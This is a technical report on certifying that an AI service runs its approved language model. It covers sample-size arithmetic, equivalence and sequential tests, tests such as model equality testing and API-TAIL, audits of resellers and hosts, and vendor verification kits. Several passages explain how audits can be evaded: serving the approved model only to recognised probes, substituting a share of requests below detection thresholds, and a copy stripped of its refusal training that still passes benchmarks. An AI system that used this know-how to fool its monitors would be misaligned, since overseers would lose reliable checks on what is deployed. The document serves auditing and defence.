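Suppose a model normally gets 80% of a benchmark's questions right, but only 70% when requests are misrouted. If 16% of requests are misrouted, the score drops by 1.6 points, and it takes about 6,800 questions to detect this reliably. If 0.8% are misrouted, the score drops by 0.08 points, and it takes 2.7 million. A fault 20 times rarer takes 400 times as many questions to detect because N grows with 1/ρ². The number of probes needed to catch one unmistakable answer grows only with 1/ρ, from 18 to 373, because normal answers don't hide an unmistakable one, but they do dilute its effect on an average.

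Small drops in quality are easy to miss even when they affect every request. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic added a limit on answer length to a system prompt on 16 April, after weeks of internal testing found no problem. Broader tests then showed a 3% fall in quality, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April. If the 3% fall means three points on a benchmark where the model normally scores 80%, detecting it with 95% power takes about 1,900 questions.

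The certifier can count outliers only if the substitute often gives answers that the approved model almost never gives. The number of queries needed then grows as 1/ρ instead of 1/ρ². Zhang and colleagues ask services for random numbers or strings, which models produce with characteristic biases, and train a classifier to score how unusual each answer would be for the approved model. Across a set of commercial models, separating a service with 40% substitution from one with none took roughly 8 queries, and the number doubled each time the substitution rate halved, reaching 64 at 5%.

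Those figures come from a diagnostic that ranks honest and diluted services against each other. The test meant for deployment fixes in advance how often an honest service gives untypical answers. This guards against false alarms, but the number of queries needed then grows as 1/ρ². With 80 queries, the test caught 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, counting only the 218 of 272 model pairs whose answers differed enough. The other 54 pairs included close relatives from the same model family, which are the most likely cheap substitutes. *API-TAIL* used a different method with 200 requests and caught its main substitutes between 33% and 100% of the time at a 10% substitution rate. The ideal count of 29 is therefore a minimum, and a certifier should plan for several times as many.

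### Comparing whole distributions

Some changes to a model produce no clearly wrong answers. A quantized model may give the same answers as the original in slightly different proportions, so the certifier has to compare the two models' answer distributions.

Computer scientists have worked out how many samples this takes in the worst case. The certifier knows the approved model's distribution P over n possible outcomes and can draw samples from the served model's distribution Q. The test must pass the service if Q = P and flag it if the total variation distance between them is at least ε. As Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability*, explain, a fixed error rate requires on the order of

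√n / ε²

samples, meaning that number multiplied by some constant.

The square root comes from the same arithmetic as the birthday problem. Suppose the approved model picks evenly from all 10,000 four-digit strings, while the served model picks evenly from only 5,000 of them, and the certifier doesn't know which. The distance between the two distributions is ½, which is very large. Yet only repeated strings can reveal the difference, and 20 samples from either model will almost certainly contain none. With 200 samples, the certifier can expect about two matching pairs from the approved model and four from the served one. Repeats start to appear at around √n samples, here 100, and *Testing Distribution Identity Efficiently* (2009) cites this comparison as a well-known reason why no test can do better.

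For whole texts, n is far too large. A 50-token answer from a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens has about 10²⁵⁵ possible values, so the formula gives around 10¹²⁸ samples. Real language is less varied, but even ten plausible tokens at each position would give 10⁵⁰ texts and require 10²⁵ samples. Any set of long answers that is practical to collect will probably contain no exact repeats.

The certifier can avoid this by making n smaller. Asking for single-token answers reduces n to the size of the vocabulary, and asking for one random digit reduces it to about ten. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the general theory doesn't account for the certifier's freedom to choose the prompts. They use that freedom to select border inputs, which leave only a few tied tokens as possible answers.

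Another way is to give partial credit for similar texts. The test that Gao and colleagues recommend counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It then compares the average similarity within each model's answers with the average similarity between the two models' answers. If the models match, the two averages should be about equal. As answers got longer, a version that counted only identical answers lost power quickly, while the position-by-position version kept its power best.

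The added structure creates a blind spot. Suppose one model answers "red car" or "blue bus" with equal probability, and another answers "red bus" or "blue car", also with equal probability. The two never give the same answer, so their distance is 1, the maximum. But at each position they use the same words with the same frequencies, so the position-by-position test cannot tell them apart with any number of samples. Quantization and fine-tuning are unlikely to produce this pattern, but a certifier who worries about deliberate evasion should combine tests with different blind spots.

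### Certifying a match

All of these tests look for a difference, and a test with too few probes will pass almost anything. To certify a match, the certifier has to reverse the burden of proof:

1. Before collecting data, set a tolerance m, the largest difference that is acceptable.
2. Make the null hypothesis "the true difference is m or more, in either direction".
3. Send the probes and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference.
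4. Certify the service only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance.

Statisticians call this the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) because the certifier must rule out both a difference of +m and one of −m, each at the 5% level. If the true difference is outside the tolerance, the service has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

Suppose the approved model refuses 90% of a large pool of borderline requests, and the certifier accepts any refusal rate from 85% to 95%. The table shows three possible results.

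| Probes | Refusals | 90% interval | Ordinary test finds a difference | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89 | 83.9% to 94.1% | no | no |
| 400 | 356 | 86.4% to 91.6% | no | yes |
| 4,000 | 3,540 | 87.7% to 89.3% | yes | yes |

The first two services refused the same share of requests and would both pass an ordinary test, but only the second result rules out a refusal rate below 85%. The third service almost certainly does differ from the approved model, but the difference is small enough to accept. With 100 probes, even a perfect match would be certified only 13% of the time, because it would have to refuse exactly 90 requests. With 400 probes, it would pass about nine times in ten.

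A run of unmistakable probes with no deviations gives the same kind of certificate. With 299 such probes, the certifier can reject the hypothesis that 1% or more of the answers deviate, again at the 5% level.

Published claims of equivalence rarely meet this standard. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model matches its original, and none had set a numerical tolerance in advance. Singh also shows how to save probes by giving both models the same questions. The count then depends on p, the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong:

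N = (1.64 + 0.84)² · p / m²

In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a 7-billion-weight model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics questions, though 9.1% of the questions were answered correctly by the first version alone and 8.5% by the second alone. By this formula, certifying the two as equal to within 2 points takes 2,730 questions. That is too few, because the formula gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of success and both must succeed, so two versions with no real difference would pass only about 60% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the 0.84 should be 1.28, which raises the count to about 3,780.

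Certifiers should base the tolerance on how the model will be used, not on their budget, even though halving the tolerance quadruples the number of questions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) allowed a difference of 5 points within a group of eight models because the gap between that group and another was 30 to 48 points, and repeated the analysis with 3 and 7 points. Five points might be fine for comparing models' general quality, but for refusals of requests about weapons, it would let a provider answer one request in twenty that the approved model refuses.

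Allowing a tolerance for an entire distribution requires many more samples. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studies tests that must accept any distance up to ε₁ and flag any distance of at least ε₂. When ε₁ is half of ε₂, the number of samples grows with n/log n instead of √n. For single-token answers from a vocabulary of 128,256, that means about 10,900 samples instead of 358, before the constants and the dependence on ε. This is a strong reason to certify a few chosen measures and use tests of whole distributions only to raise alarms.

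### Checking again and again

A provider can change the model an hour after passing the test, so the certifier has to keep testing. An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year, and with a 5% false-alarm rate it will flag a service that still matches the approved model about 438 times.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%, each hourly test must use a threshold of 0.05/8,760, or 1 in 175,200. The required number of samples rises far less than the threshold falls. When n is large, the number that Diakonikolas and colleagues prove necessary grows with the square root of ln(1/δ), so it about doubles. A test of averages needs 3.4 times as many samples to keep its power at 95%.

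The correction can also leave a test unable to detect any change, however large. Chauvin and colleagues use a permutation test to compare ten log-probability responses with ten earlier ones. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 responses into two equal groups, and swapping the groups gives the same gap, so the smallest valid p-value is about 1 in 92,000, which is above the corrected threshold. Eleven responses on each side would be enough to make detection possible.

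Separate hourly tests also discard evidence, since a change too small to detect in any one hour may be obvious over a week. Sequential tests add up the evidence as it arrives. In one approach, the certifier places imaginary bets against the claim that the service matches. The stake starts at 1, and after each probe the certifier multiplies it by a number that depends on the answer and averages at most 1 if the claim is true. By Ville's inequality, if the service matches, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs. The certifier can therefore check the stake after every probe and flag the service as soon as the stake reaches 20.

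A tester could also use the JailbreakBench probes to bet that a tenth of the requests go to the replacement model. The expected compliance rate is then 11.7%, against 2% under a match, so each compliance multiplies the stake by 5.85 and each refusal multiplies it by 0.90. If the replacement actually handles every request, the first two probes will usually raise the stake to 34, which is enough to conclude that the deployed model doesn't match.

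Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a test of this kind for a regulator who can access a certified model only through its public interface. In their test, a small neural network learns from earlier answers how to bet. The researchers removed the safety training from three models by fine-tuning and scored the toxicity of the answers. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, and more heavily altered versions took fewer samples. False alarms stayed below 5%.

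The test also accepts a tolerance, but its null hypothesis is that the difference is within that tolerance. A year without an alarm therefore does not establish that the deployed model is within tolerance, and the certifier still needs an equivalence test. Richter and colleagues also say that their test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors.

A bet that has run for a long time is slow to detect a change. After 1,000 JailbreakBench probes to a matching service, the stake has typically shrunk to around 10⁻²⁹. If the provider then starts sending a tenth of the requests to the replacement, the stake will take about 600 more probes to reach 20. Change-point detection avoids this delay. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends it for deployed models but reports no experiments. The classic version, which dates from E. S. Page's 1954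 work on industrial inspection, never lets the stake fall below 1, so old evidence of a match cannot offset evidence of a new change.

False alarms will eventually occur, and the certifier controls how often by setting the threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay before a real alarm. In a simulation in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), a question-answering model's error rate passed the permitted level at step 280, and the alarm came at around step 500.

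With the JailbreakBench bets, a threshold of 8,760 guarantees an average of at least 8,760 probes between false alarms, which is a year at one probe an hour. At that pace, the certifier would flag a complete replacement after about six hours. If the replacement answered only a tenth of the requests, detection would take a little over three days on average, longer than the 53 hours that Prime Intellect's intruder went unnoticed. Ten probes an hour would cut this detection time to about ten hours, with the threshold raised tenfold to keep false alarms equally rare.

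## Testing a live service against the approved model

Log probability tracking and B3IT compare a service with its own earlier behavior, so they cannot show that the provider was serving the approved model at the start. Three tests published between 2024 and 2026 compare the service with the approved model. Each needs only the text of the service's answers and a trusted copy of the approved model. They differ mainly in how much an honest service may differ from that copy.

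### Model equality testing

In the earliest of these tests, by Gao and colleagues, the certifier sends the same prompts to both models several times and measures the gap between the two sets of answers. The measure, called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), depends on a kernel, k, which is a rule for scoring how similar two answers are. The one that worked best, the Hamming kernel, is the position-by-position count from the previous section. If y and y′ are two of the approved model's answers to a prompt, and z and z′ are two of the served model's, then

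MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

where E stands for the average over all such pairs and all prompts. If the models match, the terms cancel.

Suppose the prompt asks for a three-letter word and the kernel counts the letters on which two answers agree. The approved model answers "cat", "cat" and "cot", and the served model answers "dog", "dig" and "dog". The three pairs of approved answers agree on 3, 2 and 2 letters, an average of 2.33, and the served answers have the same average. Of the nine pairs that take one answer from each model, only the two that match "cot" with "dog" share a letter, so the average is 0.22. The MMD is 2.33 + 2.33 − 2 × 0.22 = 4.22. If the served model had answered "cat", "cot" and "cat", the MMD would have been −0.44, because chance can push the estimate slightly below 0 when the models match.

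Gao and colleagues found the threshold by drawing both sets of answers from the approved model 1,000 times and recording how large the MMD became by chance. A permutation test also works, but six answers are too few because the p-value could not fall below 10%.

The test's median power of 77.4% comes from simulations that used an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts. The prompts were fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the models continued for up to 50 tokens. The test is weak at telling 16-bit precision from full precision, but this matters less because many certifiers would accept that difference.

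Live services usually return text instead of tokens, so the researchers tested them by comparing characters, which lowered the test's statistical power. The test still detected every swap between unrelated models, but it distinguished Llama 3 8B from its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, only 76% of the time.

In their summer 2024 audit of commercial services, Gao and colleagues accepted either the full-precision or the FP16 version of each model and flagged a service only if its answers differed from both. A service running either version can be wrongly flagged only if the test mistakenly rejects that version, so the false-alarm rate stays within its limit. The researchers ran each test ten times at a 1% false-alarm rate and failed any service flagged in at least half of the runs.

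Of the 31 Llama endpoints, 11 failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon Bedrock's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The results are dated, since newer models have replaced those versions of Llama and the providers may have changed their systems.

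Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's release as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. But its answers also varied less than the reference model's. When asked to continue a fragment about a book, it named the same publisher and year in all three answers that the paper reprints, while the reference model gave varying answers. A low temperature could produce this pattern without any change to the weights, and the MMD does not show whether the temperature or the weights differed.

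### The rank-based uniformity test

Sending the same prompt ten times is expensive, and a provider could notice it. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), Zhu, Ye and colleagues propose a test that sends each prompt only once. They used 100 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each prompt, the certifier gets one answer from the service and generates 100 locally with the approved model.

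The certifier then scores each answer. At every position in the answer, the certifier uses the approved model to order the whole vocabulary from most to least likely, and notes the place of the token that appears. The score is the average natural logarithm of these places. For example, an answer whose four tokens were in places 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores (ln 3)/4, or 0.27. If the service's answer scores higher than 37 of the 100 local answers, its rank is 0.37. The certifier breaks ties at random.

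If the models match, the service's answer comes from the same distribution as the 100 local answers, so it is equally likely to land in any of the 101 positions. This holds whether the approved model's answers to a prompt are varied or nearly identical, so the certifier can pool ranks from unrelated prompts. Over 100 prompts, about ten ranks should fall in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1.

A model that picks less likely tokens pushes the ranks towards 1, and a lower temperature pushes them towards 0. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far n ranks are from an even spread:

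ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i))²

where r_(i) is the i-th smallest rank. The certifier flags the service if the p-value is below 5%, which for 100 prompts means a value of ω² above about 0.46.

Evenly distributed ranks do not prove a match, because different answers can have the same score. For example, an answer that uses the second most likely token and then the most likely one scores the same as an answer that uses the most likely token and then the second most likely.

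Zhu and colleagues compared their test with the MMD test by replacing between 0% and 100% of the answers with those of an altered model. They averaged each test's power over these substitution rates, so a perfect test would score close to 1 and a useless one about 0.05.

| Alteration | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization, three models | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| 8-bit quantization, three models | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
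| Hidden system prompt that removes safeguards, two models | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

The rank test outperformed the MMD test on all three 4-bit models and with every hidden system prompt, but neither could reliably detect 8-bit quantization. Both tests used 100 requests to the service, but the rank test also used 10,000 local answers. The MMD test used only ten prompts, compared with 25 in Gao and colleagues' simulations.

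The two tests mostly agreed on live services. Both flagged Llama 3.2 3B at Nebius and Novita in at least 94% of trials. They disagreed about Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, which the MMD test flagged in every trial and the rank test flagged in 19%. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

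They also ran the same model files on two types of Nvidia processor. With Llama, the rank test flagged this harmless change in 9% of trials and the MMD test in 14%, compared with an intended rate of 5% for both.

### Strict and broad null hypotheses

The tests correctly detected a difference in distributions in both cases, although a missing space or a change of processor would ordinarily count as a false alarm. The tests' null hypothesis was that the served model behaves exactly like one reference copy with one set of settings. An honest provider can make that hypothesis false by choosing another temperature, penalising repeated words or adding a system prompt.

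The alternative is to test a composite null hypothesis, which states that the service matches the approved model in at least one legitimate configuration. The certifier lists these configurations as a set, C, and the test must keep its false-alarm rate low for every one of them. Gao and colleagues listed two configurations.

A longer list of accepted settings protects honest providers but makes substitution easier to hide. Suppose the approved model answers "heads" 70% of the time at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 raises this to about 80%, and raising it to 2 lowers it to about 60%. The certifier asks 400 times. A strict test that allows only temperature 1 flags the service at 261 heads or fewer, or 299 or more. A broad test that allows any temperature from 0.6 to 2 flags it only at 223 or fewer, or 334 or more.

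| Served system | Share of "heads" | Strict test flags it | Broad test flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved model at temperature 0.6 | 80% | over 99% of the time | about 5% |
| A tenth of requests go to a model that always says "tails" | 63% | 84% | 0.2% |

The strict test detects the substitution, but an honest provider also fails it almost every time. Both the substituted model and the honest provider pass the broad test. More probes would not help, because an honest service could produce the 63% rate at some permitted temperature. The certifier has to shorten the list of permitted settings or measure something that legitimate settings and substitution affect differently.

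### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL*, which the company TokenRhythm published in October 2026, takes the second approach. Temperature affects every answer in a batch, while partial substitution affects only the answers that come from the other model. The test therefore adjusts for any shift across the whole batch, then counts the answers that still look unusual.

It uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, which is high for unlikely tokens. The certifier sends 200 different prompts once each and then does the following:

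1. Run every answer through the approved model and calculate the surprisal s_t of each token, along with the mean H_t and variance σ_t² of the surprisal that the model's own choice of token would have had at that point.
2. Calculate a standardised score for the whole answer, z(T) = Σ_t (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ_t σ_t²), where all the quantities depend on the temperature T.
3. Repeat this for every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01, and keep the one at which the 200 scores add up to nearly zero.
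4. Count the answers that score above 3 at that temperature, and flag the service if there are more than the threshold allows.

For example, a model might have a vocabulary of three tokens whose probabilities at T = 1 are 67%, 24% and 9% throughout a 20-token answer. The approved model's answers then have a mean total surprisal of 16.6 and a standard deviation of 2.9. An answer that uses the three tokens 13, 5 and 2 times scores 0.2, while one that uses them 8, 6 and 6 times scores 3.3 and counts as atypical. If that second answer is scored at T = 1.5, where the rarer tokens are more likely, its score drops to 1.9.

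If the whole batch looks like the second answer, the fitted temperature rises and the scores return to normal, but if only a tenth of the answers do, it hardly changes. In one set-up with short answers, replacing 10% of them with another model's raised the fitted temperature from 0.50 to 0.57. The original 0.50 matched the temperature specified in the requests, so a certifier who approved a particular temperature can also use the fitted value to check it.

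To set the threshold, the researchers ran the approved model locally in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. These covered different temperatures, limits on which tokens the software may sample, repetition penalties, a default system prompt and lower precision. For each configuration, they simulated 2,000 honest audits and found the count that 95% of the audits did not exceed. The threshold is the highest of these counts.

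If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, only about 0.3 answers in 200 would score above 3. The actual thresholds allowed between 5 and 8 such answers. Most of that allowance covers settings that a change of temperature cannot imitate, but it also makes a substituted model harder to detect. At a 10% substitution rate, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the other model, and with a threshold of 7, the test detects the substitution only if at least eight answers score above 3.

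TokenRhythm tried the test on 26 apparently honest endpoints, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B. "Short" requests used a fixed temperature and allowed up to 30 tokens. "Long" requests used each provider's default settings and allowed up to 400. The last column gives the test's power against one substitute for each model, an older Qwen release and a smaller model from the Gemma family.

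| Model and requests | Threshold | Highest false-alarm rate | Power at 10% substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 7 | 3.5% | 33% |
| Qwen, long | 5 | 0.2% | 69% |
| Gemma, short | 8 | 0.3% | 89% |
| Gemma, long | 5 | 6.9% | 100% |

The substitutes included older, smaller and unrelated models, tested in 16 cases. Power was at least 69% in 13 cases and zero in one. The zero was for the older release, Qwen3.6-27B, when its long answers came from the developer's own platform. Power rose only to 7% when this model answered a quarter of the requests. Answers from the same release at another provider were detectable 69% of the time, so detection depends on the substitute's settings as well as its weights.

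TokenRhythm recalibrated the two earlier tests to tolerate the same legitimate configurations, and their power fell to zero when a substitute model handled 10% of requests. The comparison used short answers and gave the MMD test two answers per prompt from each side, which is not how its designers used it. In a separate check with ten answers per prompt, the MMD test still had zero power against both substitutes, even when they handled 25% of requests. Nobody else appears to have repeated these comparisons. The result is plausible, though, because a legitimate change of temperature can shift every rank or similarity score, while a 10% substitution shifts only a tenth of them.

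Most of API-TAIL's advantage comes from fitting the temperature. With the temperature fixed at 1, API-TAIL's power fell to zero in three of the four set-ups in the table.

The false-alarm figures deserve some caution because nobody inspected the weights behind the endpoints classed as honest. TokenRhythm classed an endpoint as honest if the provider advertised at least 8-bit precision or gave no figure, mentioned no system prompt of its own, and obeyed the temperature setting. If one of the 26 endpoints was secretly substituting another model, its low alarm rate would be a missed detection. TokenRhythm also simulated the substitutions by mixing real answers from the other models with local answers from the approved one.

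An audit costs less than $0.16 in requests and takes two to eight minutes on one processor, but it requires the approved model's weights. When the researchers used only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, the most that many services reveal, the test's power on Qwen's long answers dropped from 69% to 8%.

### Fixing the legitimate configurations in advance

A researcher auditing a service from outside has to guess which settings honest providers use. A certifier has a large advantage because it can state them as a condition of approval. Adding a configuration to the list of permitted ones can raise the threshold but never lower it, so each setting the provider agrees not to change can only help the test.

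Qwen's developer applies a presence penalty of about 1.5, which makes the model less likely to reuse words. *API-TAIL* includes five penalty settings in its list. Without them, the test flagged the developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers. A certifier who forbids penalties without checking how the developer runs the model could therefore reject the original model.

Before testing the service, the certifier can fix the configurations as follows:

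1. Go through the settings recorded at approval and write down the permitted values of each, such as one temperature, no penalties, one exact system prompt, and BF16 or FP8 precision.
2. Require the service to refuse requests for any other value, and send some to check that it does.
3. Run the approved model locally in each permitted combination, using different prompts from those in the test.
4. Simulate many honest audits of each combination, and set a threshold that keeps false alarms rare even for the worst one.
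5. Try the test on a deployment that the certifier has independent reason to trust, ideally the one the auditor examined.
6. Record the list, the threshold and the number of probes before collecting any answers from the service.

If there are too many combinations to run, the most important to test are the extremes of each setting and any settings that interact. Fixing the configurations in advance prevents the certifier from adding one later to excuse a failure or removing one to produce a failure. TokenRhythm also fixed its configurations and thresholds before scoring any answers from the services.

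The list should reflect what the auditor examined, even where common practice is looser. *API-TAIL*'s list includes versions of the models with 4-bit weights, and the test flagged the three 4-bit Qwen endpoints in less than 1% of audits. That is the right result if 4-bit copies are acceptable, but if the auditor approved only the 16-bit model, the test missed a change that saves a provider money. The test did flag a Qwen endpoint that added its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, even though the list includes a default system prompt.

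Comparing answers with a shared random seed would remove much of this uncertainty, but it requires the provider's cooperation.

### Audits of resellers and hosts in 2026

Resellers are the hardest services to audit because they often sell closed models, whose weights the certifier cannot run. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they get it. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals with no clear public identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had shut down by the time of writing.

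The researchers audited eight models at each of three popular resellers, using the official services as the reference. LLMmap, the fingerprinting tool, matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to a model other than the one advertised. It identified one reseller's GPT-4o-mini as Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The two score almost the same on GPQA Diamond's science questions, 44.6% and 42.9%, so a certifier relying on that benchmark would probably have missed the swap. The gap was wider on competition mathematics, 14.4% compared with 3.3%.

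They also ran model equality testing on the same 24 endpoints. The test flagged 11 endpoints when the prompts were mathematics problems and 16 when they were science questions. Passing on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that an endpoint would pass on another.

A service can pass these tests and still perform much worse than the official one, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did at all three resellers. LLMmap recognised it as the right model at each of them, and model equality testing with mathematics problems found no difference. But its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was 84% on the official service and about 37% at each reseller. Each reseller's answers matched the official service's on between 49.57% and 49.65% of questions. This similarity suggests a common cause, which the researchers could not identify.

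Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested these methods on six endpoints they set up themselves, three serving the claimed model and three serving a substitute. Model equality testing wrongly flagged the claimed model 4.7% of the time and missed the substitutes 18.7% of the time. LLMmap's corresponding error rates were 3% and 5%. Each substitute was a completely different model or version and handled every request, so the figures don't measure how well either method detects partial substitution.

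Companies that host open-weight models are easier to check, since a trusted reference exists. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, compared six companies' versions of a DeepSeek model with the developer's official service. They sent 600 requests to each host, spread over 12 fixed prompts, and asked for one token each time. They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of answers, which for a single prompt is

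KL = Σ_i q_i ln(q_i / p_i)

where q_i is the served model's probability of token i and p_i is the reference's. It is 0 for a perfect match. They grouped rare tokens together, averaged over the 12 prompts, and subtracted the value that chance alone would produce.

The official service, tested against itself, scored −0.0007 and passed. All six hosts failed, with scores from 0.12 to 0.57. For comparison, the divergence is about 0.12 when a reference model chooses one token 70% of the time and another 30%, and the served model chooses them 46% and 54% of the time.

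All six comparisons failed under a strict null hypothesis, which required the hosts to reproduce one reference service on one occasion and made no allowance for other legitimate configurations. Wu and colleagues say that a failure does not identify a changed model, lower precision or a different routing policy as the cause. The scores also did not predict how well each host did on GPQA Diamond. A certifier could use such a result as a reason to ask the host about its settings, but not to conclude that the host substituted the model.

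A service can also do well on average and still have occasional bad runs. The researchers generated 20 texts of 500 tokens on each host and measured how far each text's average surprisal was from the value expected under the reference. StreamLake had the lowest median deviation of all seven services, including the official one, but its worst text deviated more than that of any other service except DigitalOcean. With only 20 texts per service, this may be chance, but it is a reason for certifiers to examine the extremes as well as the average.

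### Verification kits from developers

Developers of open models have their own reason to care how well hosts run them, because customers blame the model when a host runs it badly. In August 2025, after the same open model had performed differently on different hosts, Willison called for a conformance suite that providers or their customers could run. He noted that this would be easy if models were deterministic.

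Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has published a test kit called *K2 Vendor Verifier*. It sends a host 4,000 requests in which the model may call a tool, such as a search engine, and compares the answers with those of Moonshot's own service. An F1 score measures how closely the host's model matches the official one in which requests lead to a tool call. The score combines the share of the host's calls that the official service also made with the share of the official service's calls that the host also made. The kit also measures the share of tool calls that have a valid format.

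Repeated runs of the official service also differ from one another. For the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, they scored 84% on average and 82.7% at worst, so Moonshot treats any score above 80% as acceptable. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the average was 76% and the limit is 73%. Using repeated runs is a simple way to set a tolerance when nobody can list every source of variation, although the extra margin of about three points is a judgment call.

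The table shows four hosts' results for the September version, from tests in November 2025.

| Host | Agreement on when to call a tool | Valid tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 80% or more | 100% |
| Together | 80% or more | 72% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84% |

Together and Groq failed in opposite ways, so a kit with only one of these measures would have passed one of them.

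A host can have exactly the right weights and still serve the model incorrectly. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer running Moonshot's published files on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The model made 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on the official service. The main fault was in the chat template. vLLM discarded a setting it did not recognise, so the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continued the user's text instead of replying. An empty message in the conversation history also appeared in the prompt as a piece of program code.

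After Moonshot and the engineer fixed the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007. Much of the remaining gap came from calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service runs a component called the Enforcer that prevents such calls, and vLLM had no equivalent. A certifier using an official service as the reference therefore has to decide whether such components are part of the approved model. If the auditor examined the model with the Enforcer running, a host without it is serving a different system from the one the auditor examined.

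Moonshot later released a broader kit alongside its K2.6 model. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd benchmark results users reported came from wrong sampling settings. The company's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 (which limits sampling to the most likely tokens) when the model reasons before answering. The kit first checks that a host also enforces the required settings. The host must reject any request that tries to change them, as EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* explains. This reduces the number of legitimate configurations before the main tests begin.

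The other five checks cover reading text in images, understanding pictures, competition mathematics, tool calls and programming. The mathematics problems need very long answers, which expose quantization damage and memory faults that short benchmarks miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, so a certifier could run it at approval and after major updates, but not hourly.

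Other developers have followed. MiniMax publishes a verifier for companies that host its M2 models, and OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* is a guide for people who run or use its open models. These kits are mainly useful for finding honest mistakes in serving software. None of the six checks in Moonshot's newer kit tests whether the model refuses harmful requests. The copy that Prime Intellect's intruder installed no longer refused such requests but kept its scores on science questions and tool use, so a copy like it might well pass all six.

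## When the provider can recognise the test or hide a difference

The tests described so far assume that a probe gets the same treatment as any other request, and that the two models answer some of the certifier's prompts differently. A served model that doesn't match can pass if either assumption is false, or if the difference is real but too small to measure. These failures have different remedies, so it helps to name them:

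- Test recognition: the service answers probes with the approved model and other requests with something else.
- Small differences: the two models differ on ordinary inputs, but by too little for the number of probes the certifier can afford.
- Hidden inputs: the two models differ only on inputs that nobody will think to try.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen's diesel vehicles are a well-documented case of test recognition. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that every vehicle sold in the United States needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles with software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving,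 the vehicles emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level.

The affected vehicles went back to the 2009 model year, but the EPA issued its first notice of violation only in September 2015. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

The laboratory readings accurately reflected how the vehicles ran in the laboratory. Repeating the same test would have produced the same readings, so a bigger sample could not have exposed the software. A week after its first notice, the EPA announced it would add screening for such devices to its compliance checks.

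An online company can also mislead a regulator if it can see what the regulator is looking for. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators were using to find scam advertisements, ran the same searches, and deleted what it found. The regulators' searches then made the platform look much better than it did to its users.

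Auditors and users can also see different systems without anyone intending to cheat. Godinot's doctoral thesis, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, defended in February 2026, gives an example from TikTok, whose research interface did not let researchers find some videos that were available on the website. A certifier who accepts a special account or a dedicated test address from a provider runs the same risk.

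### What recognition does to the numbers

Godinot defines an audit as manipulated if the auditor and a user would get different answers to at least one input. For a partial replacement, this means the substitution rate can differ between probes and ordinary requests. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) write the rate as a function of the request. The rate can also depend on how busy the service is or how much the request resembles an audit query.

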